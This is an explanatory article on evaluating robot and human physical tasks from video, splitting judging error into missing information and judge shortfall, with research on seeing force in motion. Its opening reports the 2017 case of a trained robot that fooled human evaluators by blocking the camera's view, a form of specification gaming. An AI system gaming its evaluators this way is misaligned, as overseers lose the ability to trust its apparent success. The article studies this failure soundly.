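# Judging Physical Behavior from Recordings: Missing Information versus Judgments That Stay Hard

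## What does it mean to judge physical behavior from a recording?

Judging physical behavior from a recording means deciding, from video or other recorded data, how well a robot or a person did a physical task. Roboticists rely on these judgments to evaluate robots and to train them. The judge can be a person or an AI model that accepts video, and has only what the recording equipment captured. The missing information can lead to mistakes bad enough to teach a robot the wrong behavior.

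In 2017, OpenAI, working with DeepMind, trained simulated robots on people's opinions of short video clips. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a robot that had to grasp an object. Its hand moved between the camera and the object and held nothing, but to the evaluators it seemed to be grasping the object. From that angle, a hand in front of an object can look much like a hand around it.

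Nobody programmed the trick, and the robot did not need to represent the evaluators or their beliefs to learn it. Training strengthened whatever movements the evaluators approved of, including those that blocked their view. OpenAI responded by adding thick white lines to the picture, which made depth easier to estimate. The company did not publish how often the false grasp fooled evaluators, with or without the lines. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) later listed the case among behaviors that satisfy an objective as written but miss its purpose, and attributed the failure to the human feedback.

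### Demonstrations and comparisons

Roboticists call one attempt at a task, from start to finish, an episode. A policy is the rule or trained model that chooses the robot's actions during the episode. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) defines it more exactly as a mapping from all past actions and observations to a probability distribution over the next action. Because the output is a distribution, one policy can produce different episodes from the same starting position. Some current policies are large models that control a robot directly from text and camera images (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026, *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*).

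The most direct way to teach a policy is by demonstration. A person does the task, with bare hands or by steering the robot, and the policy is trained to copy what they did. This requires someone who can do the task. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot with many joints and a body unlike a human one, which a person would struggle to steer through the right motions. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) adds tasks for which experts are scarce.

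A preference comparison requires less of the person, who watches two recordings and picks the better one. In the 2017 system, three processes ran at once: the policy acted in its simulated world, a human compared pairs of one- to two-second clips from the resulting episodes, and a reward model learned to predict the human's choices. Because the policy trained to score well with the reward model, the human had to look at less than 1% of what the robot did.

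The reward model gives each moment of a clip a number $\hat r$, which depends on the observation $o$ and the action $a$ at that moment. It adds up the numbers for each clip and turns the two totals into a probability that the human prefers clip 1:

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(o^2_t, a^2_t)}$$

Equal totals give 50%, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 3 gives about 95%. Training adjusts $\hat r$ so that these probabilities fit the recorded choices as well as possible. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that the human answers at random a tenth of the time, which caps the predicted probability at 95%. This assumption fits occasional random errors, such as a tired evaluator pressing the wrong button, but it fits the false grasp poorly because a misleading camera angle pushes every evaluator toward the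 same wrong answer.

Evaluators could abstain. A screenshot in Leike, Martic and Legg (2017), *Learning through human feedback*, DeepMind's account of the project, shows four buttons: left is better, right is better, a tie, and "Can't tell". The system discarded any pair that the evaluator marked as impossible to compare. But an evaluator who mistakenly believes that the hand has closed on the object has no reason to press "Can't tell", so the button helps only when evaluators notice that they lack information.

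Comparisons have these weaknesses, but they take little human time. Contractors given a task description of one or two sentences needed three to five seconds for an average pair of clips, and whole experiments took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. Christiano and colleagues also found that people gave more consistent answers when they compared clips than when they scored each clip on its own. In the best example, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons. Making those comparisons took a person less than an hour, while the policy trained on about 70 hours of simulated experience. OpenAI's staff then spent two hours writing a formula that rewarded backflips directly, and by their own account the resulting flip was less elegant.

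Researchers still use the method, with changes. *RobotArena ∞* (2025) compares robot policies by showing people two videos from the same simulated scene, with the same starting conditions and instruction, without telling them which policy made which video. The evaluators must also write down a reason for their choice, which made their choices more accurate. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) trains a real robot arm to fold shorts and plate toast, among other tasks. Its evaluators watch whole episodes because short clips may come from different stages of a long task, which leaves little to compare.

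### When checking is harder than doing

Anyone who trains a robot this way assumes that a person can recognize a good backflip without being able to perform or program one. Leike and colleagues explicitly assume that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behavior. Researchers call the difference in difficulty between doing a task and checking it the generator–verifier gap. *The Future of Facts* (2026) traces the idea to the distinction in psychology between recalling a fact and recognizing it, and to P versus NP, the question in computer science of whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve.

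Sudoku is a standard example of the gap between doing a task and checking the result, because filling in the grid takes a long time and checking a full grid takes almost none. The essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives other cases. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work to check as to do. The gap is inverted for a new diet, which takes one sentence to propose but years to test for whether it benefits people in general.

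The Sudoku checker can see the whole grid, so it has the same facts as the solver and less to do with them. Changing the information or tools available to either one changes how much easier checking is than solving. *RLSR* (2025) proposes widening this gap by giving an automatic judge tools that the generator lacks, such as the ability to run code or a physics engine. Judging from video usually narrows the gap, because the performer is in physical contact with the world and the judge has only pixels. Leike and colleagues' assumption concerns a user who evaluates an outcome in the environment, where more information is available than in a recording.

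Someone picking up a wet glass can feel it begin to slip and make a small correction without thinking. Roughly 1,300 nerve fibers serve the fingertips, and people react to an unexpected event at the grip in less than 200 milliseconds, according to Willemet, Huloux and Wiertlewski (2022) in *Efficient tactile encoding of object slippage*. They measured how the skin deforms in the first stages of a slip and found the pattern sufficient to predict whether the object is about to slide. A camera across the room may show only a hand and a glass that stays put, which makes it hard for a viewer to judge whether the glass was ever close to slipping.

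A robot without force information can have the same problem. In one task from *Design and Experimental Validation of Sensorless 4-Channel Bilateral Teleoperation for Low-Cost Manipulators* (2025), a robot had to spin a loose nut on a screw by rubbing it quickly with a finger. The overhead images just before and during contact looked very similar. The robot succeeded when its policy's inputs included force readings. Without them, it often stopped with its gripper overlapping the nut in the image. A human judge watching the same overhead video would have seen the same two nearly identical images.

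The performer does not always have better information than the judge, though. Someone operating a robot remotely may not feel what its fingertips touch. Handheld devices can have the same problem. *A Visuo-Tactile Data Collection System with Haptic Feedback for Coarse-to-Fine Imitation Learning* (2026) notes that pistol-style grips separate the operator's hand from the gripper, which hides the contact forces. Operators who can't feel these forces are in much the same position as the judge, so for force-sensitive work the gap between doing and judging may shrink because doing has become harder. Even when a person feels every force while demonstrating a task, a policy trained on the recording gets no force data if the equipment stores only images and positions. *TacClip* (2026) tries to fix this with a clip-on force sensor for bare fingers.

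### Four reasons a judgment can fail

Missing force is only one way for a judge of recordings to go wrong, and better equipment does not help with all of them.

Suppose a person films herself tightening a screw that joins two pieces of wood. The screwdriver turns, slows and stops, and the screw head sits flush with the surface. Whether the screw is tight depends on how hard it presses the pieces together, and a tight screw can look the same as one that needs another quarter turn. An experienced carpenter may find hints in the recording, such as a straining wrist or a bit that starts to slip. But if a tight screw and a loose one produce identical recordings, even a skilled and patient judge can't tell them apart from the recording alone, because it lacks the necessary information. A wrench that logs the twisting force would help by adding to the observation channel, which is everything about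 the episode that reaches the judge.

A fast juggling pattern poses a different problem. A sharp camera records someone juggling seven balls, and the judge has to say whether every throw went to the correct height in the correct order. Each ball is visible in every or nearly every frame, so software that tracked the balls could determine the answer, but most people watching at normal speed could not. The information is in the recording, but the judge cannot extract it. Slow motion may be enough to solve this, as may a judge who juggles, while another camera might only give an overloaded viewer more to watch. If a slow camera blurred the balls into streaks, however, the recording would lack the information needed to judge the throws.

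A recording of one successful attempt can't establish how reliable a robot is, even if the recording is physically complete and the judge reads it without a mistake. For example, an arm might take a mug out of a dishwasher and put it on a shelf unbroken while sensors log every force. The owner wants to know whether to leave the robot alone with the dishes. An arm that succeeds nine times in ten could have produced this episode, and so could an arm that succeeds five times in ten. The answer depends on how other attempts would go, with other mugs and on other days.

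Judges can also disagree when they have all the facts. Suppose a robot hands a kitchen knife to a cook, and two people who watched have to say whether the handover was careful. One says yes, because the arm moved slowly and did not let go until the cook had a firm hold. The other says no, because the blade pointed at the cook on the way. They would agree on the speed, the angle of the knife and the moment of release, but they have different standards for "careful". A force trace or a second camera would add details but would not settle how much each detail should count. Torne and colleagues start from the same difficulty, that when one episode is faster and another is safer, it is unclear which a judge should call better overall. Their evaluators name their own standards in plain language, such as speed or carefulness, and choose a winner on each.

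A wrong verdict does not show why the evaluator erred, and in the case of the 2017 hand the cause is unclear. A flat image from one camera does not measure distance, which suggests that the recording omitted the decisive fact. But the evaluators watched moving clips, which can reveal depth. The hand may look too large beside the object, or the object may stay still when the hand moves away. If the clips contained such cues, a slower or better-trained evaluator might have caught the false grasp, and the failure would be of the same kind as the juggling one. The white lines do not settle the question, since they would have helped in both cases. Settling it requires knowing how well the best possible judge could have done with the original clips, which is the quantity used to formally split judging error.

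## How can missing information be told apart from a hard judgment?

To sort a judge's mistakes by cause, we need three error rates for the same set of episodes. The true label $Y$ is the correct answer to the judge's question, such as whether a grasp succeeded. The full information $S$ is the complete physical history of one episode, including every force, contact and hidden surface but not the results of other episodes. The recording $O$ is what the judge receives through the observation channel. An ideal judge makes the fewest errors possible with the information given. Its error rate is $e(S)$ with the full information and $e(O)$ with only the recording. A real judge, human or machine, has error rate $h(O)$ with only the recording.

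Statisticians know the ideal judge's error rate as the Bayes error. *BOLT* (2025), a paper on training classifiers, defines it as the lowest probability of misclassification that any classifier can achieve. When a question has two answers, the ideal judge works out how likely each one is, given the recording, and picks the likelier. It is then wrong as often as the less likely answer turns out to be true:

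$$e(O) = \mathbb{E}\big[\min\{P(Y{=}1 \mid O),\; P(Y{=}0 \mid O)\}\big]$$

*Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (2022) gives a formula for the lowest possible error rate in two-class problems. If a recording leaves a 75% chance that the attempt succeeded, it contributes a 25% chance of error to that rate, however carefully the judge watches it.

The real judge's error rate splits into three parts:

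$$h(O) = \underbrace{e(S)}_{\text{remaining error}} + \underbrace{[e(O) - e(S)]}_{\text{channel loss}} + \underbrace{[h(O) - e(O)]}_{\text{judge's shortfall}}$$

The equation holds because $e(S)$ and $e(O)$ cancel on the right-hand side, leaving $h(O)$. The remaining error is what an ideal judge would still get wrong with full information about the episode. The channel loss is the extra error an ideal judge makes because the recording omits some of that information. The judge's shortfall is the extra error a real judge makes compared with an ideal judge shown the same thing.

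The physical history determines whether both fingers touched the mug, so the remaining error on that question is zero. The remaining error can be above zero only when the history of one episode does not determine the label, for instance because the label concerns the robot's reliability over many attempts or because people disagree about what counts as good.

Other fields drew similar distinctions earlier. Vision scientists compare people with an ideal observer, a mathematical model that makes the best possible use of an image. *An image reconstruction framework for characterizing initial visual encoding* explains that this comparison separates information lost in the eye's first encoding from inefficiencies in the later decision. *Seven components of judgmental forecasting skill* (1994) divides forecasters' performance into components, including how predictable the environment is, how faithful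 the information system is and how reliably the forecaster processes information. These three roughly match the terms of the formula.

### One hundred invented grasps

In a hypothetical example, a robot attempts 100 grasps, of which 60 succeed and 40 fail. From the only camera, the gripper looks closed around the object in all 60 successes and 20 of the failures, and open in the other 20 failures.

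The ideal judge calls the 20 open-looking grasps failures and is right every time. Of the 80 that look closed, 60 are successes, so each has a 75% chance of being a success and the judge does best by calling them all successes. It is wrong about the other 20 because nothing in the video distinguishes them from the successes. A real judge watching the same videos makes 28 errors.

A second camera on the other side of the table shows whether the gripper holds the object in every case. With both views, the ideal judge makes no errors. The full information includes everything the two cameras could record, so $e(S)$ is also zero. The real judge still makes errors in 6 cases.

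| Errors per 100 grasps | One view | Two views |
|---|---|---|
| Remaining error | 0 | 0 |
| Channel loss | 20 | 0 |
| Judge's shortfall | 8 | 6 |
| Real judge's total | 28 | 6 |

The ideal judge knows how often this robot succeeds and what its successes and failures tend to look like. The ideal agent in *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) has the same kind of knowledge, but few real judges do. Someone who assumes that nearly all grasps fail could watch the first camera's videos attentively and still judge them badly, and those extra errors would count as shortfall.

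Even so, the ideal judge can be right on average and wrong about many individual grasps. It expects 75% of the 80 closed-looking grasps to succeed, which gives the correct total of 60. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) discuss an extreme version that they call unrealistic. A judge who knows the robot's exact policy and reasons perfectly about its environment could estimate the policy's average performance correctly without watching anything. In the invented example, such a judge would know that 60 of the 100 grasps succeed but not which ones.

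As a baseline, a judge with no video does best by answering "success" every time, which gives 40 errors. With the first camera, an ideal judge makes 20 errors, 20 fewer than the baseline, while the real judge makes 28, only 12 fewer.

All of these figures depend on the proportion of successes among the episodes. Suppose only 20 of the 100 grasps succeed and, as before, every success and half the failures look closed. Then 60 grasps look closed and 40 of those are failures, so the ideal judge answers "failure" every time and gets the 20 successes wrong, just as it would without the recordings.

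Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan (2026) ran into this problem in *FailBench*, which tested 13 vision-language models (AI models that take images or video with text and answer in text) on recordings of robot attempts from 14 public sources. One model, RoboFAC-7B, had a published accuracy of 80.6% on a set in which 79.7% of the attempts were failures. On a sample of 30 failures and 30 successes, it labeled all the failures and 28 of the successes as failures. *FailBench* therefore reports balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on successes and the accuracy on failures. Guessing scores 0.50 on this measure, and RoboFAC-7B scored 0.53 on that sample.

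The example also treats every error as equally bad. The formula still works if each error is weighted by its severity, but the ideal verdicts may change. If approving a failed grasp were more than three times as bad as rejecting a good one, the ideal judge would reject all 80 closed-looking grasps.

### Why more information can hurt only a real judge

Channel loss can't be negative, because a judge with the full history can always do at least as well as an ideal judge with only the recording. The judge with the full history could work out what the camera would have recorded, ignore everything else and give the same verdict as the ideal judge. If the camera adds random noise, the judge can add the same kind of noise. Similarly, adding a force sensor to a camera can't make an ideal judge do worse, because the judge can ignore the sensor.

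The statistician David Blackwell extended this reasoning to a general ranking of information sources, beginning with *Comparison of Experiments* (1951). One source ranks at least as high as another if someone could produce the second from the first by discarding detail or adding noise, without consulting the truth again. Blackwell's theorem shows that this holds exactly when a person who uses information optimally does at least as well with the first source in every possible decision. *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953) shows that when only two states of the world are possible, two kinds of error are enough to describe the ranking. For someone judging whether a robot succeeded, these are approving a failure and rejecting a success. At any given rate of wrong approvals, the higher-ranked source allows a rate of wrong rejections at least as low as the other source does.

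Many pairs of sources can't be ranked overall. For example, a force trace and a second camera each capture things the other misses, so which is better depends on the question. An ideal judge does at least as well with both as with either one alone.

A related result from information theory, the data-processing inequality, covers what anyone does to a recording afterwards. If the recording depends on the label only through the physical history, then

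$$I(Y;O) \le I(Y;S)$$

where $I$ is the mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. By the same inequality, no processing of $O$ can increase the information it carries about $Y$. Slow motion, sharpening and cropping therefore can't lower $e(O)$. The condition matters, because a clip saved under the name "failed_07" would give away the label by a route that has nothing to do with the camera.

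Real judges can still gain from processing. Navasardyan and colleagues gave a model four frames of each episode and the task instruction, and had it draw a box around the region needed to judge the outcome. They then cropped the fixed cameras' images to that box and passed them to the judge. With Gemini 3 Flash in both roles, mean balanced accuracy rose from 0.773 to 0.797. Cropping corrected 223 verdicts and made 160 correct ones wrong. Since a cropped video contains nothing that the original lacks, the net gain must have come from the judge making better use of information it already had.

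A sensor can also add information without preventing any mistakes. Suppose a new sensor splits the 80 closed-looking grasps into 40 with a 90% chance of success and 40 with a 60% chance. The ideal judge is now better informed about each grasp, but "success" is still the best verdict in both groups. The expected number of errors is therefore still 20, with 4 in the first group and 16 in the second.

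The guarantee fails for a real judge. Whitmeyer (2023), in *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules*, gives a small example of overreaction that fits robot grasps. Accepting a good grasp gains 20 points, accepting a bad one loses 30 and rejecting any grasp gains nothing, so the judge should accept only when the chance of a good grasp is above 60%. Before seeing any evidence, the judge puts that chance at 50% and would reject. A sensor then gives a mildly encouraging reading that should raise the chance to 56.25%, which is still too low. A judge who overreacts and raises it to 62.5% accepts the grasp and loses nearly two points on average, but would have lost nothing without the sensor.

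Underreaction is less harmful. Whitmeyer notes earlier proofs that a judge whose beliefs always move too little can never do worse with some information than with none, but such a judge can do worse with more information than with less. For example, suppose a coarse sensor's readings justify putting the chance of a good grasp at either 0% or 75%. A cautious judge who moves only half as far from 50% as the evidence warrants treats the 75% reading as 62.5%, correctly accepts, and earns 5 points per grasp on average. A finer sensor splits the 75% reading into 62.5% and 87.5%. Both still justify accepting, but the judge treats the lower one as 56.25% and rejects. Average earnings fall to about 4.6 points, although the finer sensor includes everything the coarse one measured.

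Whitmeyer studies judges who distort the correct probabilities in the same way whatever the source of the evidence. He proves that, among them, only a judge with no distortion is never worse off with more information and can always gain from it in some decision.

### What a drop in errors shows

When an engineer adds a sensor and the real judge's errors fall, it is tempting to read the drop as the amount of error the old recording caused. If $O^+$ is the recording with the sensor added, the drop has two parts:

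$$h(O) - h(O^+) = [e(O) - e(O^+)] + \big([h(O) - e(O)] - [h(O^+) - e(O^+)]\big)$$

The first part is the fall in channel loss, and the second is the change in the judge's shortfall. In the invented example, adding the second camera removed 22 errors. Channel loss accounted for 20 of them, and the other 2 came from the judge's shortfall shrinking from 8 to 6, perhaps because two views are easier to read. If the judge had instead found two screens confusing and erred on 25 grasps, errors would have dropped by only 3. An engineer might then have concluded that the first camera missed almost nothing, although its channel loss was still 20.

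*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines the value of a signal as the reduction in expected loss when the signal is used optimally. It adds that people may misread a signal or give it too much or too little weight, so their results can be worse than optimal use would allow.

In some experiments, the designers can calculate from the study design the best score possible with the information shown, before testing anyone. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization*, give the example of someone deciding whether to salt a parking lot overnight. Failing to salt on a freezing night loses 100 points, and salting needlessly loses 10. The average forecast low is always 5°C, but the uncertainty around it varies from night to night. A display that shows only the average therefore looks the same every night, and even a perfect reader scores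 −7.96, the same as someone who ignores it. Adding the range of likely temperatures to the display raises the best possible score to −5.69.

Wu and colleagues also split the reader's shortfall into two parts. People may fail to respond differently to displays that carry different information, or they may notice the difference and still choose the wrong action. Someone judging a grasp might overlook a gap between finger and object, or see it and wrongly decide that it doesn't matter. A yes-or-no verdict makes the two hard to separate because many different beliefs lead to the same answer. Wu and colleagues suggest asking for the belief directly, as a probability.

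*The effect of multispectral image fusion enhancement on human efficiency* (Bittner, Schill and colleagues, 2017) applied such an analysis to images from real sensors. The team photographed a ring with a gap in it using visible-light, night-vision and thermal cameras, and merged pairs of images by several methods. Twenty-eight people had to say which of eight directions the gap faced. The team also calculated how well an ideal observer would do with each kind of image, which was possible because each kind had only 80 versions and they had generated the added noise themselves. For visible light combined with thermal, people were least efficient with the merging method that carried the most information. Bittner and colleagues warn that human scores alone can't show whether a difference comes from the images or from the people.

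### Where the formula stops

The formula requires one agreed answer for each episode. In *The relative contribution of color and material in object selection*, people chose which of two objects was more similar to a target. The paper notes that an ideal observer can't be defined for this task because the choice has no well-defined correct answer. It suggests rewarding people for a choice that does have a correct answer, for example by making color a sign of some property that matters to them. Asking which of two handovers was more careful raises the same problem, so the formula applies only after someone has fixed a standard for "careful". If raters hold different standards, each standard gives a different $Y$ and its own split.

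Wrong labels can also cause a correct judgment to be counted as an error. If the person who labeled an episode watched the same misleading video as the judge, they may have labeled a false grasp a success. Navasardyan and colleagues took their labels from whoever had collected each recording. They checked about a quarter of the episodes by hand and replaced those whose labels were wrong or ambiguous.

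A harder problem is that $e(O)$ is rarely known. *Evaluating State-of-the-Art Classification Models Against Bayes Optimality* (2021) calls the exact Bayes error almost always intractable for real tasks because computing it takes complete knowledge of how the data arise. For robot video, this would mean knowing how likely every possible clip is after a success and after a failure.

A model trained on the recordings gives an upper bound on $e(O)$. The bound is the model's error rate on new episodes, apart from sampling error, because an ideal judge does at least as well as any model. Suppose a model judging from one view errs on 23 of the 100 invented grasps. Then $e(O)$ is at most 23, and the human judge, who erred on 28, has a shortfall of at least 5. These two counts aren't enough to determine how many of the 23 errors were due to the camera and how many to the model's limits. A model that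 erred on 35 would not tighten the bound, since the human's 28 is already lower.

Other estimates have different weaknesses. *BOLT* derives an upper bound on the Bayes error, and researchers can estimate that bound from training data. *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* avoids training a model by averaging the probability of the less likely class over many examples. This works if the probabilities are right, but for robot videos they might have to come from human raters, whose overconfidence would distort the estimate.

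An upper bound on the ideal judge's error, $e(O)$, can show that a judge fell short, but showing that a camera caused errors requires a lower bound. The most direct evidence is a success and a failure with identical recordings, because no judge can get both right. The frequency of such pairs sets a minimum for $e(O)$, and controlled experiments with people can further narrow the range of possible values.

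The best of the 13 models in the study by Navasardyan and colleagues averaged 0.77 balanced accuracy over all sources, but no model scored above 0.60 on assembly tasks that depend on contact. A score of 0.60 shows only that an ideal judge would do at least that well, not that the cameras missed the information needed to do better. Four of the sources had also recorded force or sound, but none of the models received either, so the study can't show how much those signals would have helped.

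Individual mistakes are sometimes easier to explain. In one episode, a robot was supposed to put grapes in a box, but its gripper never closed. The grapes seemed to be in the gripper from one camera, but two other cameras showed them still on the table. The model Gemma-4-31B-it received all three views and answered that the robot had succeeded. This error was a shortfall in the model, because the recording contained the evidence it needed.

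### What counts as intrinsic difficulty

People who call a judgment intrinsically difficult may mean different parts of the formula. *Evaluating State-of-the-Art Classification Models Against Bayes Optimality* treats the Bayes error as a natural measure of a task's hardness and ranks standard datasets by it. For a recorded episode, the Bayes error is $e(O)$, the remaining error plus the channel loss. This measure makes sense for a fixed collection of images, since the images are all anyone will ever have. For a robot, it would mean that moving the camera could change how intrinsically hard a grasp is to judge.

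An error that nearly everyone makes can still come from the judges rather than the task. If nearly everyone misjudges a fast juggling pattern, slow playback can remove the error without changing the throws. There is a case for counting the judges' shortfall as part of the difficulty, since a laboratory that relies on human evaluators faces a difficult task whatever the cause. But shortfalls also vary a great deal from judge to judge. For an average pair of the 13 models that Navasardyan and colleagues tested, both models were wrong on only 28% of the episodes that either got wrong. After they set aside two models that answered "failure" almost regardless of the video, only 59 of the 2,197 attempts were misjudged by all of the other eleven.

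Counting the errors a real judge would make with full information is a flawed alternative, because the count depends on how someone presents the information. A person might judge a grasp less accurately from its full history, printed as a table of every force at every millisecond, than from a short video.

It is therefore clearest to use "intrinsic difficulty" only for the remaining error, $e(S)$, which depends on the question and the kind of episodes but not on the camera or the judge. The shortfall should be reported as a separate number, along with who judged, what they saw and how long they had. By this definition, deciding whether a juggler made every throw correctly has no intrinsic difficulty, even if hardly anyone can judge it at full speed.

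## How much force and contact can people see in a video?

A camera does not measure force, but forces change how things move, and a camera records movement. Newton's second law connects the two:

$$F_{\text{net}} = m\,a$$

A viewer who knows an object's mass and can work out its acceleration from the video can calculate the net force on it. Video therefore carries some information about force, though people commonly assume it doesn't. Channel loss occurs when the viewer doesn't know the mass, or when several forces cancel so that nothing moves. When the evidence is on the screen but people misread it, the problem is a judge's shortfall.

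### Judging weight from moving dots

The psychologists Runeson and Frykholm (1981, 1983) argued that people can see forces in movement. They called their principle the kinematic specification of dynamics. Kinematics describes motion alone, such as positions and speeds, while dynamics also covers the masses and forces that produce it. Someone lifting a heavy box has to lean to stay balanced, and the lean depends on the weight. Because lifters can't avoid leaning, observers should be able to judge the weight from the lean.

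In the 1981 experiment, people wearing reflective patches on their heads and major joints lifted a box from the floor to waist height, and observers saw only the moving patches. Before each block of five judgments, the observers watched a lift of medium weight and learned the box's weight. Bingham (1987), in *Kinematic Form and Scaling*, reports that they judged the other weights with good accuracy. When lifters tried to fake the weight, observers could tell with fair accuracy both the real weight and the weight the lifter wanted them to believe. The deception still had some effect, because lifting slowly made a box look heavier.

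Valenti and Costall (1997) report in *Visual Perception of Lifted Weight From Kinematic and Static (Photographic) Displays* that people viewing such displays are sometimes nearly as accurate as people who lift the boxes themselves. Their six studies compared videos with photographs taken from them. People could distinguish weights well from a photograph of someone walking with the box or setting it on a table, but for the lift itself they did well only with video. A still picture can therefore contain evidence of a force, at least when a body has to adjust its posture to resist that force.

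### When different weights produce the same movement

Bingham tested how well observers could judge a lifted weight when the lifter couldn't lean. Three people did one-arm curls with their backs flat against a wall and their elbows on a block, and nine students judged the weights from videos showing only patches of tape on the lifters. When the students had no reference weight, the true weight accounted for 34% to 59% of the variation in their estimates, depending on the lifter.

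A second experiment removed almost every cue except the elbow's movement. Lifters wore wrist braces and no shoulder patch, and no weight was at the limit of what they could lift. The true weight now accounted for 5% of the variation for one lifter and 2% for the other. Telling observers the weight of a sample lift raised these figures to 10% and 21%.

In each experiment, one man curled the same five weights, from 15 to 35 pounds, and the figures without a reference were 34% and 2%. Bingham concludes that movement at the shoulder and wrist carried useful information. The comparison is imperfect because 35 pounds was the most the first man could curl, while the second could curl it three times in a row.

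Bingham then measured the arm's speed directly as two other men curled weights of 4 to 14 kilograms. The motion barely changed between light and medium weights. Only the heaviest weights slowed the arm, mainly in the middle of the curl, where the forearm is horizontal and the load has the most leverage. Bingham proposed that people stiffen their muscles in proportion to the load, which preserves the movement until they run out of power.

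A weight bouncing on a spring shows why this hides the load. For a simple spring of stiffness $k$, one bounce takes

$$T = 2\pi\sqrt{\frac{m}{k}}$$

Doubling both the mass and the stiffness leaves the period $T$ unchanged. The weight follows the same path at the same speed, although the spring pulls twice as hard. If the two weights and springs also look alike, the videos are identical. Similarly, the elbow moves in much the same way in a light and a medium curl, although the medium curl takes more force.

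Even when the movement does vary with the weight, a viewer may not know how to convert it into pounds. One of Bingham's lifters was a woman who could curl at most 20 pounds. Observers could see how hard she was working, but they needed to know her strength to convert that effort into pounds. The line Bingham fitted to their estimates puts her 10-pound curl at about 26 pounds when they had no reference, and at about 13 once they knew the weight of a sample lift and her maximum. Their estimates of her effort, as a percentage of her maximum, stayed the same throughout.

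### Cues that mislead

Critics of Runeson and Frykholm argue that people judge weight from rough cues, such as a slow lift suggesting a heavy box, rather than perceiving weight itself. These cues often work, but they can fail when something other than weight changes the movement. In Bingham's second experiment, one lifter happened to nod slightly while curling the lightest weight, and observers apparently took the nod as a sign of a heavier one.

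Hamilton, Joyce and colleagues (2005) provide the clearest evidence for the critics in *Kinematic cues in perceptual weight judgement and their origins in box lifting*. They first looked for movements that vary with weight. Ten people lifted identical-looking boxes of 50 to 850 grams without knowing which one they had. The best clue was how long the fingers stayed on the box before it rose. On average, this grasp time accounted for 34% of the variation in weight, compared with 19% for the duration of the lift and 8% for the time taken to put the box down.

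Observers relied instead on how long the lift took. The team filmed an actor at 250 frames per second, then selected frames to lengthen or shorten each part of the movement separately. The duration of the lift accounted for 28% of the variation in judged weight. In another experiment, the team varied the grasp and the first eighth of a second of the lift by equal proportions. The start of the lift accounted for 15% of the variation in judgments and the grasp for only 2%.

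Hamilton and colleagues suggest three possible reasons why observers neglected the duration of the grasp: it may be too brief to time by eye, observers may already be looking toward the box's destination, or still fingers may attract little attention. The grasps in the last experiment lasted one to five frames of the video observers saw. Software could have counted those frames, so the information was in the video and the judges failed to use it.

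An object's size is another cue to its weight. In *The relative influences of movement kinematics and extrinsic object characteristics*, Grierson, Ohson and Lyons (2013) showed people an actor lifting small, medium and large boxes that weighed 25, 50 or 75 pounds. Some displays showed only moving points for the actor, the box or both, and one was ordinary video. Box size and the lifter's movement independently affected viewers' weight estimates. Size is a reasonable guide when bigger boxes tend to be heavier, but it is misleading when a large box holds something light, such as pillows. Ordinary video still produced the best estimates, so the additional cues helped more than they hurt.

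Bingham responds to such failures by arguing that motion specifies a force only to the extent that the force has a unique effect on the motion, and that the principle was never a claim that every force is visible. This makes the two positions easier to reconcile, since Runeson and Frykholm's principle mainly concerns what an ideal judge could learn from a recording, while the critics describe real judges. People can misuse a perfectly informative cue or use an unreliable one because no better cue is available.

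The experiments' results may not apply well to robots. Hamilton and colleagues kept lifters from knowing the weight because people who repeatedly lift a known weight settle into much the same movement whatever the box weighs. A robot arm whose motors correct every deviation from a planned path can lift an empty box and a full one along nearly the same path at nearly the same speed, even on the first attempt, as long as the motors are strong enough. It also doesn't need to lean if it is bolted to the floor.

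### Experienced observers and measured effort

Ergonomists judge force from video because strenuous jobs can injure people. In *Relationships between observational estimates and physical measurements of upper limb activity*, Lowe and Krieg (2009) tested 29 ergonomists with about nine years' experience on average. The ergonomists watched single-camera video of workers driving large screws into lumber with an electric drill, and could pause it or slow it down. Electrodes on the workers' forearms and shoulders measured muscle activity as a percentage of the maximum.

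On average, the ergonomists overestimated how hard the workers were exerting themselves. They estimated the peak of an exertion more accurately than its average level. One put the average exertion at 84% of maximum for almost half of each work cycle, a level Lowe and Krieg doubt a person could sustain. Muscle activity is only an indirect measure of force, so the exact size of the overestimate is uncertain.

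The ergonomists judged timing better than force. Sixteen of them estimated the number and length of the exertions and the length of the work cycle, which together give the share of time spent exerting force. Lowe and Krieg excluded two ergonomists who gave impossible answers, such as four exertions of 8 seconds each in a 22-second cycle. The other 14 showed no significant tendency to guess too high or too low. Viewers can tell when a push starts and ends because they can see the drill bit meet the screw and leave it, but they have no equally obvious sign of how hard the push is.

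Observers may not overestimate force in every task. Lowe and Krieg contrast their result with an experiment by Marshall and Armstrong (2004), whose observers watched people use a machine with built-in force sensors. Those observers overestimated low forces and underestimated high ones, which could happen if they stayed near the middle of the scale when unsure.

*Inter-observer reliability of forceful exertion analysis based on video-recordings* (Bao, Howard and colleagues, 2010) found a similar gap between strength and timing in real workplaces. Three ergonomists used a 0-to-10 scale to rate exertions in 12 jobs, including sorting lumber and assembling windows. For each exertion, one ergonomist rated it on site and the other two rated it from video. The table shows their agreement as intraclass correlations, where 1 means perfect agreement and values near 0 mean the ratings hardly distinguish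 one exertion from another.

| Type of exertion | Agreement on strength | Agreement on share of time |
|---|---|---|
| Lifting | 0.52 | 0.87 |
| Pushing or pulling | 0.57 | 0.86 |
| Pinch grip | 0.39 | 0.90 |
| Power grip (whole hand) | −0.13 | 0.88 |

These figures measure agreement, which doesn't guarantee accuracy because three people can make the same mistake. But poor agreement shows that at least some ratings were wrong. Agreement was worst for power grips, such as a hand around a caulk gun or a screwdriver.

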